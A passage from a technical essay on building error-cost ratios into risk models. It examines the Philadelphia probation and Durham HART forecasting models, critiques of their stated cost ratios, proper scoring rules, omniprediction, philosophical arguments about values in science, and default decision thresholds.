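The clinical studies tested class balancing, which is common but is not the best form of cost-aware training. Balancing weights positive cases by 99 for a disease that affects 1% of patients and by 2.3 for one that affects 30%, regardless of how harmful it is to miss each disease. Andersen and colleagues suggest that a milder balance, such as one positive for every four negatives, might distort the probabilities less. For a disease that affects 4% of patients, this would reduce the weight from 24 to 6, but a patient with a 4% risk would still get a predicted probability of 20%.

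A weight based on a carefully chosen cost ratio distorts the predicted probabilities by the same formula, but the developer has a reason for choosing it and can publish it. The tailored scoring rules that Buja and colleagues proposed avoid this distortion because they remain proper, but none of these clinical studies tested them.

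## Can the chosen costs be read from the model? Philadelphia and Durham

In 2005, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to help it predict which of the roughly 50,000 people it supervised would commit murder. A typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200 people and saw each about once a month, so the department wanted to concentrate on the few most dangerous. Its officials chose a cost ratio, and the researchers built it into the training. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, later used a similar method for suspects in custody. In both cases, enough figures are on record for outsiders to check whether the models reflected the costs that officials intended.

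### A ratio of 10 to 1

Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, obtained the ratio in several conversations with the department. Officials thought it very serious to miss someone who would go on to kill or try to kill. They worried much less about flagging someone wrongly, because the main loss would be the cost of extra services, which might be worth providing anyway. When the researchers pushed for a number, the officials broadly agreed that a miss was about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

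A case counted as positive if prosecutors charged the person with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of the start of supervision. Of the 30,000 training cases, 322 were positive, about 1.1%. A logistic regression with a 50% cut-off flagged two people, one of them wrongly. The researchers preferred a random forest and built the cost ratio into the samples used to grow its trees.

If the algorithm drew those samples at random, nearly every group at the end of a tree's branches would have a majority of negatives. Berk and colleagues therefore split the training cases into positives and negatives and set how many the algorithm drew from each. Drawing more positives gives more of the final groups a positive majority, so more trees vote to flag.

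In theory, the cost ratio determines the size of the strata. Counting each of the 322 positives ten times gives 3,220 positives to 29,678 negatives, so about 10% of each sample should be positive. But this calculation may not hold exactly for a forest, because each tree votes yes or no instead of outputting a probability. The researchers adjusted the strata by trial and error and settled on a forest that made 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives. These counts use only the votes of trees that had not trained on the case being classified. The forest made 9.5 false positives for each false negative, which the researchers called very close to the target cost ratio of 10.

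The study reports these errors but not the final size of the strata, so a reader can see the forest's results but not the ratio used to build it. The researchers add that ratios between 7 and 12 didn't change the results enough for anyone involved to object. This is reassuring about the forecasts, but it also means an outsider could hardly tell from them whether the department had chosen 7 or 12.

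### Seed's objection

Paul Seed of King's College London objected in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, a letter to the journal. He argued that the researchers had treated an error ratio as a cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 10, they should have flagged each person whose own probability was at least 9.1%.

The study's test sample contained 33,190 cases that had played no part in building the forest:

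| | Not charged with homicide | Charged with homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 30,652 | 198 |
| Flagged | 2,193 | 147 |

At the department's cost ratio of 10, the forest's 2,193 false alarms and 198 missed positives cost as much as 4,173 false alarms (2,193 + 10 × 198). Flagging nobody would have cost less: it would have missed all 345 positives, the equivalent of 3,450 false alarms. (Seed gives 3,480 because he counts 348 positives.)

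In general, if a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the forest does at least as well as flagging nobody when

2,193 + 198r ≤ 345r

and therefore when r is at least 2,193/147, or 14.9. The comparison changes as follows:

| Cost ratio | Cost of the forest's errors | Cost of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,173 | 3,450 |
| 15 | 5,163 | 5,175 |
| 20 | 6,153 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 21,993 | 34,500 |

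Only 6.3% of the people the forest flagged were later charged, well below the 9.1% threshold, and the least risky of them presumably had an even lower risk. The forest therefore flagged people as if a miss were more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, although everyone involved believed the figure was 10.

An error ratio gives little information about costs. If the department had ignored the records and flagged 9.5% of the people in the test sample at random, it would have made about 3,120 false positives and 312 false negatives, an error ratio of 10. Random flagging would therefore have fully passed the researchers' check for whether the results reflected the department's values.

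If a system's error ratio equals the cost ratio, the system is better than flagging nobody only if it catches more positive cases than it misses. This is because its false positives and false negatives have the same total cost. Flagging nobody would remove the false positives, which saves as much as the existing misses cost, but it would add a miss for every positive case the system had caught. The Philadelphia forest caught 43% of positive cases, so a forest with its record would have been worse than flagging nobody at a cost ratio equal to its error ratio.

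Seed thought the comparison was unfair to logistic regression, since it flagged almost nobody because of the 50% cut-off. He wanted the forest compared with a carefully built regression that used a 9.1% cut-off. The forest might still have won, because the risk of a homicide charge fell steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then levelled off, a pattern that an ordinary regression fits badly. But Berk and colleagues had compared a regression that ignored the department's costs with a forest that included them, so they couldn't separate the benefit of the forest from that of the lower threshold.

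### What a flag meant

Flagged people were eligible for a special unit in which each officer had fewer than 20 cases. The unit offered frequent meetings, cognitive behavioural therapy for those who needed it, and help with health, literacy and finding work. Berk and colleagues write that the purpose was not to decide who should go back to prison. Seed therefore misread a false positive as holding someone in prison unnecessarily.

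If a false alarm means some extra attention and a literacy class, a ratio of 10 to 1 looks very low for a missed homicide. Seed suspected that the ratio was too low even though he was comparing homicide with needless imprisonment. The officials' reaction to the forest also suggests that they cared more about misses than they had said. They were pleased with a flagged group in which about 7% would be charged. Flagging a group at that risk is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The department may well have been right to use the flags, but its stated ratio doesn't justify them.

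Seed's calculation also depends on two assumptions about what happens to the people concerned. The first is that everyone whom prosecutors didn't charge was harmless. Berk and colleagues say that fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead to an arrest. Suppose that for each person charged, another had done the same without being caught, and that the forest flagged both kinds of offender at the same rate. True positives would double to 294, false positives would fall to 2,046, and flagging would be worthwhile at any cost ratio above 7.

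The second assumption is that flagging a future killer prevents the killing, since the cost matrix gives a true positive a cost of zero. But the researchers said nobody yet knew whether the services would prevent homicides. Some people committed new crimes before the unit could do anything for them, and two parolees were shot dead. If the unit prevented only half of the homicides, flagging would be half as valuable, and it would be justified only if a miss were about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. Both assumptions therefore matter more than whether the ratio is 10 or 15.

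A written threshold would have revealed the disagreement earlier. With calibrated probabilities, the researchers could have told the officials that a ratio of 10 meant giving no extra help to a person with an 8% chance of a homicide charge. The officials could then have accepted this or chosen a higher ratio. With resampling, the officials instead got a table of errors to approve, which appeared to confirm their answer.

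### From 10 to 2.6

*Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes three later random forests that the department used from 2009. Barnes and Hyatt write that none of the early homicide models made live forecasts. This is hard to reconcile with Berk and colleagues, who describe a special unit that was already taking people the forest had flagged. The later models certainly affected people's supervision, and by early 2012 they had made nearly 115,000 forecasts.

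These models sorted new cases into three groups. High risk meant a serious offence within two years (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime), moderate risk meant only less serious offences, and low risk meant none. The department's leaders again told the researchers that missing a high-risk offender was 10 times as bad as needlessly supervising someone as high risk, although the serious offences now included robbery and assault as well as homicide.

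A model built with that ratio put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise. Its leaders had calculated that they had enough staff to supervise about 15% of cases as high risk. After several more attempts, the researchers produced models that fitted this limit. The third of these, Model C, made 11,700 high-risk false positives and 4,468 false negatives on the data used to build it. Barnes and Hyatt divide the first number by the second and conclude that the department considered a false negative about 2.6 times as costly as a false positive.

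Nobody in the department seems to have said this. Its leaders first gave a ratio of 10, then said they couldn't supervise so many people. Both statements were reasonable, but the first was about harm and the second about staff. The figure of 2.6 combines both with the model's accuracy, so a probationer who read it might conclude that the department considered a robbery or a rape only 2.6 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment.

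A system with calibrated probabilities could have kept the cost ratio separate from the limit on supervision places. The department would write down a ratio of 10, which implies a threshold of 9.1%, and then supervise the riskiest 15% of cases. Suppose it ran out of places at a risk of 20%. It would then want to closely supervise everyone between 9.1% and 20% but lack the officers to do so, and it could cite the number of such people when asking the city for more officers.

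Barnes and Hyatt also ran Model C on probation cases from 2001, which none of the three models had used in training:

| | Data used to build Model C | Cases from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk false positives | 11,700 | 1,781 |
| High-risk false negatives | 4,468 | 878 |
| High-risk true positives | 7,112 | 472 |
| Error ratio | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Share of serious offenders flagged as high risk | 61% | 35% |

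The error ratio fell from 2.6 to 2.0, although the model and the department's values were the same in both columns.

If the cost ratio had been 2.6, Model C's errors on the 2001 cases would have cost as much as 4,064 false alarms, compared with 3,510 for flagging nobody as high risk. At the department leaders' original ratio of 10, the model would have been clearly worth using, with a cost of 10,561 compared with 13,500. The leaders' original ratio therefore justifies Model C better than the ratio that the researchers later attributed to it.

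The old cases may make the model look worse than it was, because offending in the city had changed. But the first column may make it look better than it was, because a tree could have learned from one of a person's cases and been tested on another. Each tree was tested on cases left out of its own sample, but more than a third of the offenders had several cases in the data.

Whether a case counts as a false positive also depends on how long the researchers follow it. Of the cases from 2001 that Model C flagged as high risk, 21% were followed by a new serious offence within two years and almost 45% within eight. Many of the apparent false positives were cases in which the offence came after the two-year limit, so a longer limit would have lowered the error ratio without any change in the chosen costs.

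### Changing the ratio

The department revised the balance of errors. On the 2001 cases, the first live model made 1.5 high-risk false positives for each false negative, the second 1.75 and the third 2.0. Because all three ratios come from the same cases, they show that the models became more cautious. According to Barnes and Hyatt, the department had learned that many of the people forecast as high risk were already supervised at that level, and that almost half of its high-risk group were in jail on any given day. It therefore had room to supervise more people as high risk. Its leaders had become more comfortable with large caseloads, but they didn't necessarily think a missed offender was worse than before.

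Each revision came with a new model. The researchers conservatively estimate that they built, examined and discarded at least 30 random forests to produce the three that went into use. Some of this work served purposes other than changing the cost ratio, such as adding juvenile records. Lowering the threshold on an existing model only adds people to the high-risk group, but replacing the model moves some people in and others out. Neither these people nor their officers can tell whether they were moved because the department changed the cost ratio or because the new model has different trees.

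Like the clinic with its weighted model, the department could have moved the cut-off, which would have been simpler than retraining. Model C had 500 trees, and each case went into the group that got the most votes from them. The department could have changed the number of votes needed for a high-risk forecast, but it would still have had to use past cases to find out what level of risk each number of votes corresponded to.

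### Durham's custody model

Geoffrey Barnes later worked with Durham Constabulary on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART. When the police arrest someone in England, a custody officer decides whether to release the suspect on bail, hold them or deal with the offence out of court. HART, a random forest of 509 trees, advised on this decision. The developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, with the same three risk groups and two-year period as the Philadelphia models. Suspects with a moderate-risk forecast could be eligible for Checkpoint, a programme offering an alternative to prosecution.

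Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013. Sheena Urwin, who became the force's head of criminal justice, writes that the organisation decides the cost ratios in such a model. But the figures in her results under the heading of cost ratios are again counts of errors, divided by one another. With three risk groups there are six possible errors, and she calculates several ratios from them:

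| | Data used to build HART | Cases from 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk false positives for each high-risk false negative | 2.80 | 2.18 |
| Overestimates of risk for each underestimate | 1.94 | 2.26 |
| Low-risk suspects forecast as high for each high-risk suspect forecast as low | 2.19 | 3.07 |

Urwin concludes that the model became more cautious on the 2013 cases. The second and third ratios support this, but the first contradicts it. HART itself had not changed; the same 509 trees, with whatever costs had gone into them, were applied to different suspects. Recorded sexual offences in the area had risen steeply and violent offences had also become more common, so the suspects' behaviour had changed too.

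The error the force most wanted to avoid was a low-risk forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence. Barnes told the University of Cambridge that he and the Durham police had built a system that was 98% accurate at avoiding this error. The figure is correct in that about 98% of the suspects whom HART forecast as low risk were not later arrested for a serious offence. However, only 12% of all suspects were arrested for one, so low-risk labels assigned at random would have been 88% accurate by the same measure.

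Of the suspects who were later arrested for serious offences, HART had forecast 53% as high risk, 41% as moderate and 6% as low. This is less reassuring than the 98% figure, which leaves out the 41%, about 726 custody events, even though a moderate-risk forecast could make a suspect eligible for an alternative to prosecution. HART caught slightly more of these cases than it missed, so it just meets the condition that the homicide forest failed, but no one can infer from this what cost ratio Durham wanted.

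Urwin also examined three of the 108 events in which HART made the worst error. One suspect had 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. The forecast was low risk because that category had two more votes than moderate, although 61% of the trees had predicted some kind of new offence. The suspect was later charged with arson with intent to endanger life and with grievous bodily harm, but a court found the suspect not guilty. In the other two cases, the police took no further action after arrests for sexual offences. Three cases can't represent all 108, and Urwin deliberately chose one of them. Still, they show that the model counted an arrest as a serious offence even if no conviction followed. A cost ratio for such a model should reflect the harm of missing a future arrest, which may be less than the harm people imagine from missing a murderer.

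### Asking for a justification

*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, 2018) reports that HART contained more than 4.2 million decision points. According to the paper, the force could publish all of them, but understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort. Even someone who understood them all would not find a cost ratio among them, because resampling affects how the trees split the cases and which outcome each final group predicts, and no single decision point records it.

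ALGO-CARE is a proposed checklist for police forces. Under the heading of granularity, a force is meant to consider the justifications if its tool "takes a precautionary approach towards false negatives", and whether it can justify its percentages of false positives and false negatives. These are good questions, and nobody has to read the trees to answer them. But a force could also answer them without giving a cost ratio, by saying that missing a dangerous offender is worse than a false alarm. Almost everyone would agree with that, whether the ratio was 2 or 200.

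Under a stronger version, the force would state how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm, how it put that number into the model, and how the cost of the model's errors at that number compares with the cost of flagging nobody. Philadelphia could have stated the first for its homicide model in 2009. Seed's calculation shows that the third would have been awkward to state.

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022), a report for a police trade magazine, attributes this to the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model under proper ethical and legal oversight. Barnes had called AI "infinitely adjustable", but had also warned that the model would need frequent updates with recent data. A model trained for probabilities would need such updates too, so HART's end isn't evidence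 against building costs into the training. It does show that a police force may lack the resources to keep adjusting a model, which is a reason to make at least the cost ratio easy to change.

Thompson also gives early results from a comparison with custody officers, who made their own forecasts in 2016 and 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Accuracy doesn't account for the costs of errors, so these percentages can't show whether HART's mistakes were less costly than the officers'.

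### What the two forces deserve credit for

The alternatives to these models had no well-chosen threshold. In Philadelphia, most people had received the same supervision regardless of risk. In Durham, custody officers used their own judgment and a guide to the seriousness of the current offence, and nobody had asked them how many suspects they would hold needlessly to prevent one serious crime. When officers forecast reoffending themselves, they put 61% of suspects in the moderate group and avoided both extremes, according to Oswald and colleagues. Their forecasts must also reflect some view of the costs, but that view would be even harder to infer than the one built into a random forest.

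Philadelphia's officials gave a cost ratio when the researchers asked for one, and the researchers published it. Barnes and Hyatt insist that the people who run an agency, not statisticians, should choose the balance of errors, because those people will have to live with the consequences. Berk and colleagues argued that a statistical forecast has the democratic virtue of being "transparent and debatable". Their own forecast met that standard in one important respect, because they printed the errors from the test sample. Seed needed only those four numbers and the stated ratio to show that the errors didn't fit the ratio.

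An outsider can repeat his calculation for Model C and for HART, because the counts or percentages are public for both. But with those figures they can check only whether the flags a model gave were better than none. To test a stricter or more lenient cut-off, they need each person's score as well as the outcome. The trees' votes in both forests are close to a score, but Urwin's thesis prints them for only nine of Durham's 14,882 custody events.

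## Is training for probabilities free of value judgments?

Statisticians have known since the 1960s that a model trained on log loss is only partly neutral between users who weigh errors differently. The developer never has to enter a cost ratio, but any loss that rewards honest probabilities also weighs false positives against false negatives in a particular way. This weighting affects the result whenever the model can't fit every case. Some philosophers of science object more broadly that scientists make value judgments before they report any probability.

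### The costs inside a scoring rule

Consider a user with a threshold of c. If she scales her two costs to sum to 1, a false positive costs her c and a false negative costs her 1 − c. When the model gives an ill patient a probability of q, every user with a threshold above q fails to flag the patient and pays 1 − c. When the patient is healthy, every user with a threshold below q raises a false alarm and pays c. Adding up these costs over all possible users, with a weight w(c) for each threshold, gives a loss for the model:

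loss if ill = ∫ (1 − c) × w(c) dc, from c = q to 1

loss if healthy = ∫ c × w(c) dc, from c = 0 to q

Any such loss is a proper scoring rule, because the true probability is on the right side of every user's threshold. Conversely, the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper scoring rule has this form. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) restates his theorem for machine learning.

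For the Brier score, w(c) is 1 at every threshold. The loss for an ill patient is then (1 − q)²/2, which is half the Brier score. For log loss, w(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)). The factor 1 − c cancels, so the loss for an ill patient is the integral of 1/c from q to 1, or −log(q). Log loss gives a threshold of 9.1% three times as much weight as a threshold of 50%, and a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much. Buja and colleagues show that the loss behind boosting weights the thresholds even more unevenly.

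The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold, which still involves a judgment about costs. Half of the weight goes to thresholds above 50%, which suit users who consider a false alarm worse than a miss. Few doctors who screen for a serious disease hold that view. Only 9% of the weight goes to cost ratios above 10, where a miss is more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Log loss instead gives equal weight to every doubling of the cost ratio, so ratios from 10 to 20 count as much as ratios from 1 to 2. No scoring rule can weight all thresholds equally and all doublings equally.

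### What the weights favour

The weights matter only when a model is too restricted to output the true probability for every patient. In that case, they affect which users get worse decisions.

Suppose a clinic has three groups of 100 patients, with risks of 1%, 10% and 22%, and a model that can divide them only once:

| | Separate off the 22% group | Separate off the 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 5.5% and 22% | 1% and 16% |
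| Average Brier score | 0.0919 | 0.0929 |
| Average log loss | 0.318 | 0.312 |
| Total cost at a cost ratio of 5 | 133 | 165 |
| Total cost at a cost ratio of 20 | 267 | 188 |

A model trained on the Brier score separates off the 22% group, while one trained on log loss separates off the 1% group. The first model leads to mistakes only at thresholds between 1% and 10%, and the second only at thresholds between 10% and 22%. Log loss puts more weight on the lower range. A developer who uses log loss by default has therefore favoured a hospital with a cost ratio of 20 over one with a cost ratio of 5, without having considered either.

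Real data can show the same trade-off. Buja and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to a diabetes dataset, using either log loss or a scoring rule that emphasized thresholds around 90%. Over hundreds of random splits, the tailored rule led to significantly lower costs at a threshold of 95%, where a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. At 90% the advantage was borderline, and at 50% the tailored rule did slightly worse.

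Recalibration involves the same choice. In *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, Brümmer and Doddington (2013) recalibrated a system that decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. Their adjustment could only stretch and shift the scores, so it couldn't be accurate everywhere, even though they fitted it to about 120 million scores. They also weighted the classes to emphasize the high thresholds they cared about, which affected the Brier score more than log loss. Fitting on the Brier score made the adjustment more accurate at those thresholds, while fitting on log loss made it more accurate at lower ones.

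A clinic that uses Platt scaling has to accept a similar compromise. Isotonic regression avoids it because, as Brümmer and Doddington explain, it fits the data best under every proper scoring rule at once, among all adjustments that keep the scores in order. But that order still depends on the loss used to train the original model.

### Hand's criticism of the AUC

Developers often compare finished models by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The statistician David Hand argued in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that this comparison still involves a judgment about the costs of errors. Suppose that all users apply the thresholds that match their costs. For a calibrated model, 1 − AUC is then proportional to the average cost of errors across users whose thresholds are distributed like the model's own outputs.

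The clinic's original model gave 70% of patients a risk of 1%, 20% a risk of 6% and 10% a risk of 31%, so its AUC weights the error costs implied by thresholds at those risks in the same proportions. A cruder model that merged the two lower groups would give 90% of patients a risk of 2.1%, so its AUC would put 90% of the weight on that threshold. Comparing the models by AUC therefore means judging each by the error costs of a different population of users, even though the harm of missing a case doesn't depend on which model the clinic chooses.

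One defense of the AUC is an alternative interpretation by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, cited in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), in which each user flags a fixed share of patients and all shares are equally likely. This makes the weights the same for every model, but it also counts a clinic that flags 95% of its patients as much as one that flags 5%.

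Hand proposed using one fixed distribution of costs to evaluate every model. Flores and colleagues prefer a range of costs with lower and upper limits, which they consider more intuitive. Their version of log loss averages costs over a stated range and allows for uncertainty about how common the disease will be at the clinic using the model. Someone still has to choose the range, but doctors can read it and object to it.

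### One predictor for many costs

All of this assumes that the developer trains or evaluates the model on a single loss. Computer scientists have also looked for ways to train one model that works well for many losses. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define an omnipredictor in relation to a set of losses and a class of rival rules, such as all linear classifiers. For every loss in the set, it must satisfy

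expected loss with the omnipredictor ≤ lowest expected loss of any rival + ε

where ε is a small allowance for error. Users treat the omnipredictor's outputs as true probabilities, so for yes-or-no decisions they apply the usual threshold. The best rival may be different for each loss. The guarantee therefore compares one shared model with a separate cost-trained model for every user, which is the right comparison for this debate.

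Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, in which the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The best boundary is the line x₁ = x₂ at a threshold of 50% and x₁ = x₂/4 at 20%, so no single slope suits every cost ratio, as in the simulation by Dmochowski and colleagues. An omnipredictor does nearly as well as the best line at each ratio, but it can't be linear. This is a drawback for the simple scores and short decision trees where training on costs is most useful. A more complicated model doesn't help doctors who have to apply a rule by hand, even if it matches every simple rule.

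*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) outlines why one model can serve many loss functions. The argument compares patients' actual outcomes with simulated ones, drawn with the probabilities that the model predicted. For the simulated outcomes, the predictions are the true probabilities, so no rival can do better than a user who trusts them. If switching from actual to simulated outcomes changes the expected loss of the model's own decisions by at most ε, and that of every rival by at most ε, then a rival can be better by at most 2ε on the actual outcomes. The developer can meet these conditions without knowing the true probabilities.

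The original method uses multicalibration, which requires the model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of patients as well as overall. This takes a lot of data. According to Okoroafor and colleagues, one earlier method needed a number of cases proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, compared with 1/ε² for training on a single loss. Halving ε would therefore take 1,024 times as much data instead of 4 times. Their algorithm needs almost no more data than training on a single loss, for a broad set of losses that includes every bounded proper scoring rule.

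But their model makes its predictions partly at random. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that two identical people can get different predictions, which makes auditing harder. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, had already removed the randomness for proper scoring rules, and Noarov and Roth removed it for much broader sets of losses. Both methods need close to the minimum possible amount of data. Gibbs and Tibshirani also proved that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction. In their tests on simulated data and sales forecasts, methods based on multicalibration did worse than more direct ones.

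The guarantee has to limit the set of rival rules, because Gibbs and Tibshirani show that competing with every possible rule is as hard as learning the true probabilities. At the rate they give, halving the error in those probabilities with ten measurements per patient could take about 4,000 times as much data. The developer chooses the rivals before any user specifies a cost, and that choice affects how good the guarantee is.

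The guarantee is also weak for rare outcomes, because ε is an average over everyone. In Philadelphia's test sample, prosecutors later charged about 1% of people with homicide. At a cost ratio of 10, with the two costs scaled to sum to 1, a miss costs 10/11. A model that never flagged anyone would therefore have an average cost of about 0.009 and satisfy the guarantee with an ε of 0.01. An ε of 0.001 would be meaningful, but 1/ε² would then be a million, and the researchers had 30,000 training cases. A real model might do much better than these worst-case calculations, but the theory wouldn't guarantee it.

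### Weaker guarantees

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells predictions of skin disease to clinics with different treatments and costs. If the predictions meet the paper's standard, decision calibration, a clinic that acts on them as though they were true will have the average cost they imply. It also couldn't lower that cost by using the predictions the way a clinic with different costs would. A model that gives every patient the base rate meets this standard, because the standard only compares ways of using the same predictions.

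Decision calibration is most useful when there are many possible diagnoses, because the amount of data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with their number. Decision calibration needs far less data, provided that each clinic chooses among a limited number of treatments. It mainly protects users from outcomes worse than they expected. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) adds a measure of calibration error that bounds the harm to any decision-maker and that an auditor can estimate efficiently from a sample.

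In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) study a forecaster who predicts the chance of rain each day for users with unknown costs. They measure how much more each user loses in total than if the forecaster had always predicted the actual share of rainy days. U-calibration error is the largest such difference across all bounded proper scoring rules. They proved that minimizing one rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee a small difference for every user. Their algorithm limits U-calibration error to roughly √T over T days, a rate that no algorithm can guarantee for ordinary calibration error. Over 10,000 days, √T is 100, or 1% of T.

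Always predicting the base rate is a weak benchmark, since it ignores all differences between days. The guarantee is also no better for users with easy problems than for those with hard ones. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that a user with an easier problem might prefer to run her own learning algorithm.

Omniprediction is the best reply to the technical objection, because it can perform nearly as well as models trained on each user's costs. It shows that the weights inside a scoring rule come from minimizing a single loss, and that a developer can largely avoid them. But most of the evidence is mathematical, and few developers train models this way. A clinic that trains a model with log loss can't claim these guarantees.

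### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Philosophers had a similar argument in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner's argument is clearly right about systems that only output a flag, such as Philadelphia's forest. Flagging a case means treating the evidence as strong enough to act on, which depends on a cost ratio even if nobody chose one.

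Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He added that a single hypothesis can matter to many decisions in which mistakes have very different costs, so no one standard of evidence could suit them all. The fruit grower and the builder who used the same frost forecast are an example. Jeffrey's argument is the philosophical basis for putting costs in the threshold, and a good argument against issuing only flags.

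Rudner considered this reply in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 6% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 6%, and must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. In the clinic's data, 12 of the 200 patients in the middle group were ill. With so few patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. That range includes the thresholds for cost ratios of both 10 and 20, so the clinic can't be sure that either decision is right. Whether to collect more data before using the model depends partly on how much a wrong estimate would harm patients.

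The clinic could report the range instead of a single number, but it would have to choose a method and a confidence level for that too. Rudner's argument applies again at each step, though usually with less at stake.

Proper scoring rules support Jeffrey's view when it comes to reporting a probability. Whatever a rule's weights, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability she believes, so she doesn't have to change it when the stakes rise, as she might have to change a yes-or-no verdict. But this assumes that she already has a probability to report. A developer has to produce one from limited data with a restricted model, and the choice of scoring rule can then change the probability the model gives, so Rudner is right that value judgments enter at this stage.

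Heather Douglas extended the argument to the evidence itself in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her examples, pathologists examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and later reviews of the same slides gave different tumour counts. Classifying more of the borderline slides as malignant makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose and less likely to allow a dangerous one. Even when pathologists make that choice honestly, it can affect every probability later calculated from the counts.

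Jeffrey's reply still works for some of these choices. The pathologist could record that a slide has a 60% chance of being malignant, and a model could learn from that number instead of a yes or no. But somebody has to decide which growths to look for, which animals to study and which outcome to predict. Durham's HART model, for example, predicted arrests, and a more careful estimate of the probability of arrest still wouldn't be a probability of guilt.

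### Predicting spending instead of illness

A widely used health algorithm shows how much an earlier choice can matter. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems used the algorithm to select patients for programmes that offered extra care to people with complex needs. It predicted each patient's care costs for the coming year, which the health systems treated as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

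The scores predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the programme, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

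Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a lower threshold admits more patients but the model still ranks them by expected spending. A cost-weighted loss can't fix it either. If the developer counted every missed high spender ten times, the model would still be trained to identify high spenders. Obermeyer and colleagues instead changed the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with a model trained to predict spending, and 26.7% with one trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

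Spending was a convenient outcome to predict because insurers already record it, and it may be the right one for someone who wants to reduce next year's bills. But choosing it involves a judgment about what the programme is for. Checking calibration can't reveal that judgment, because a model can be perfectly calibrated for the wrong outcome.

### A matter of degree

Training for probabilities is therefore not free of value judgments, but this doesn't favour building the cost ratio into the loss. A developer who does that still has to choose an outcome, a dataset and a type of model, and she combines the cost ratio, a further judgment, with those choices. Douglas's argument applies equally to both approaches. Only the technical objection distinguishes them, and its strength depends on how restricted the model is.

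A developer can measure how much the choice of loss affects decisions. She trains the same type of model once on log loss and once on the Brier score, recalibrates both, applies the clinic's threshold and counts the patients whose decisions differ. In the example with risks of 1%, 10% and 22%, the two versions give different decisions for all 100 patients in the middle group at a cost ratio of 10. A flexible model with plenty of data might give nearly everyone the same decision either way, and the threshold would then reflect almost all of the clinic's judgment about the two errors. To interpret the count, she also needs to know how many decisions change when she trains twice on the same loss.

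A patient can work out the clinic's cost ratio from its threshold, but not what the clinic counts as a miss. If the health systems had published a cost ratio for their programme, it would have described how bad it was to overlook an expensive patient. A patient would probably have thought it described how bad it was to overlook a sick one, unless the health system had also told her that the model predicted spending.

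## Who sets the threshold, and who can check it?

A patient can work out a clinic's cost ratio from its threshold only if the clinic chose that threshold deliberately and published it. In many systems, the threshold is a software default or a vendor's suggestion, and the people who act on the score never learn why the threshold was set at that value.

### The 50% default

scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* demonstrates how expensive the library's default cut-off of 50% can be, using the German credit data that Elkan criticized, with their cost ratio of 5. At the default, a boosted-tree model's errors on the test data cost 232. The test data contain 250 applicants, 175 of them good, so a bank that ignored the model and refused everybody, at a cost of 1 for each good customer, would have had a cost of only 175.

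The library also includes a tool that tries many cut-offs on held-out parts of the training data and keeps the one with the lowest cost. In the same example, it reduced the cost to 134. The developer has to give the tool a cost for each error, so that judgment is at least written down, if only in a script. She can still misuse the tool by tuning the cut-off on the same cases that trained the model. In the example, this makes a wide range of cut-offs appear to have almost no cost, because the model has memorized those cases.

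A comment in the code mistakenly recommends a threshold of 1/5 for a calibrated model, but the formula gives 1/6. A bank that followed the comment would be acting as if the cost ratio were 4 instead of 5. The difference is small, and a reader can find the mistake only because the costs and the threshold appear side by side.

### Sepsis alerts

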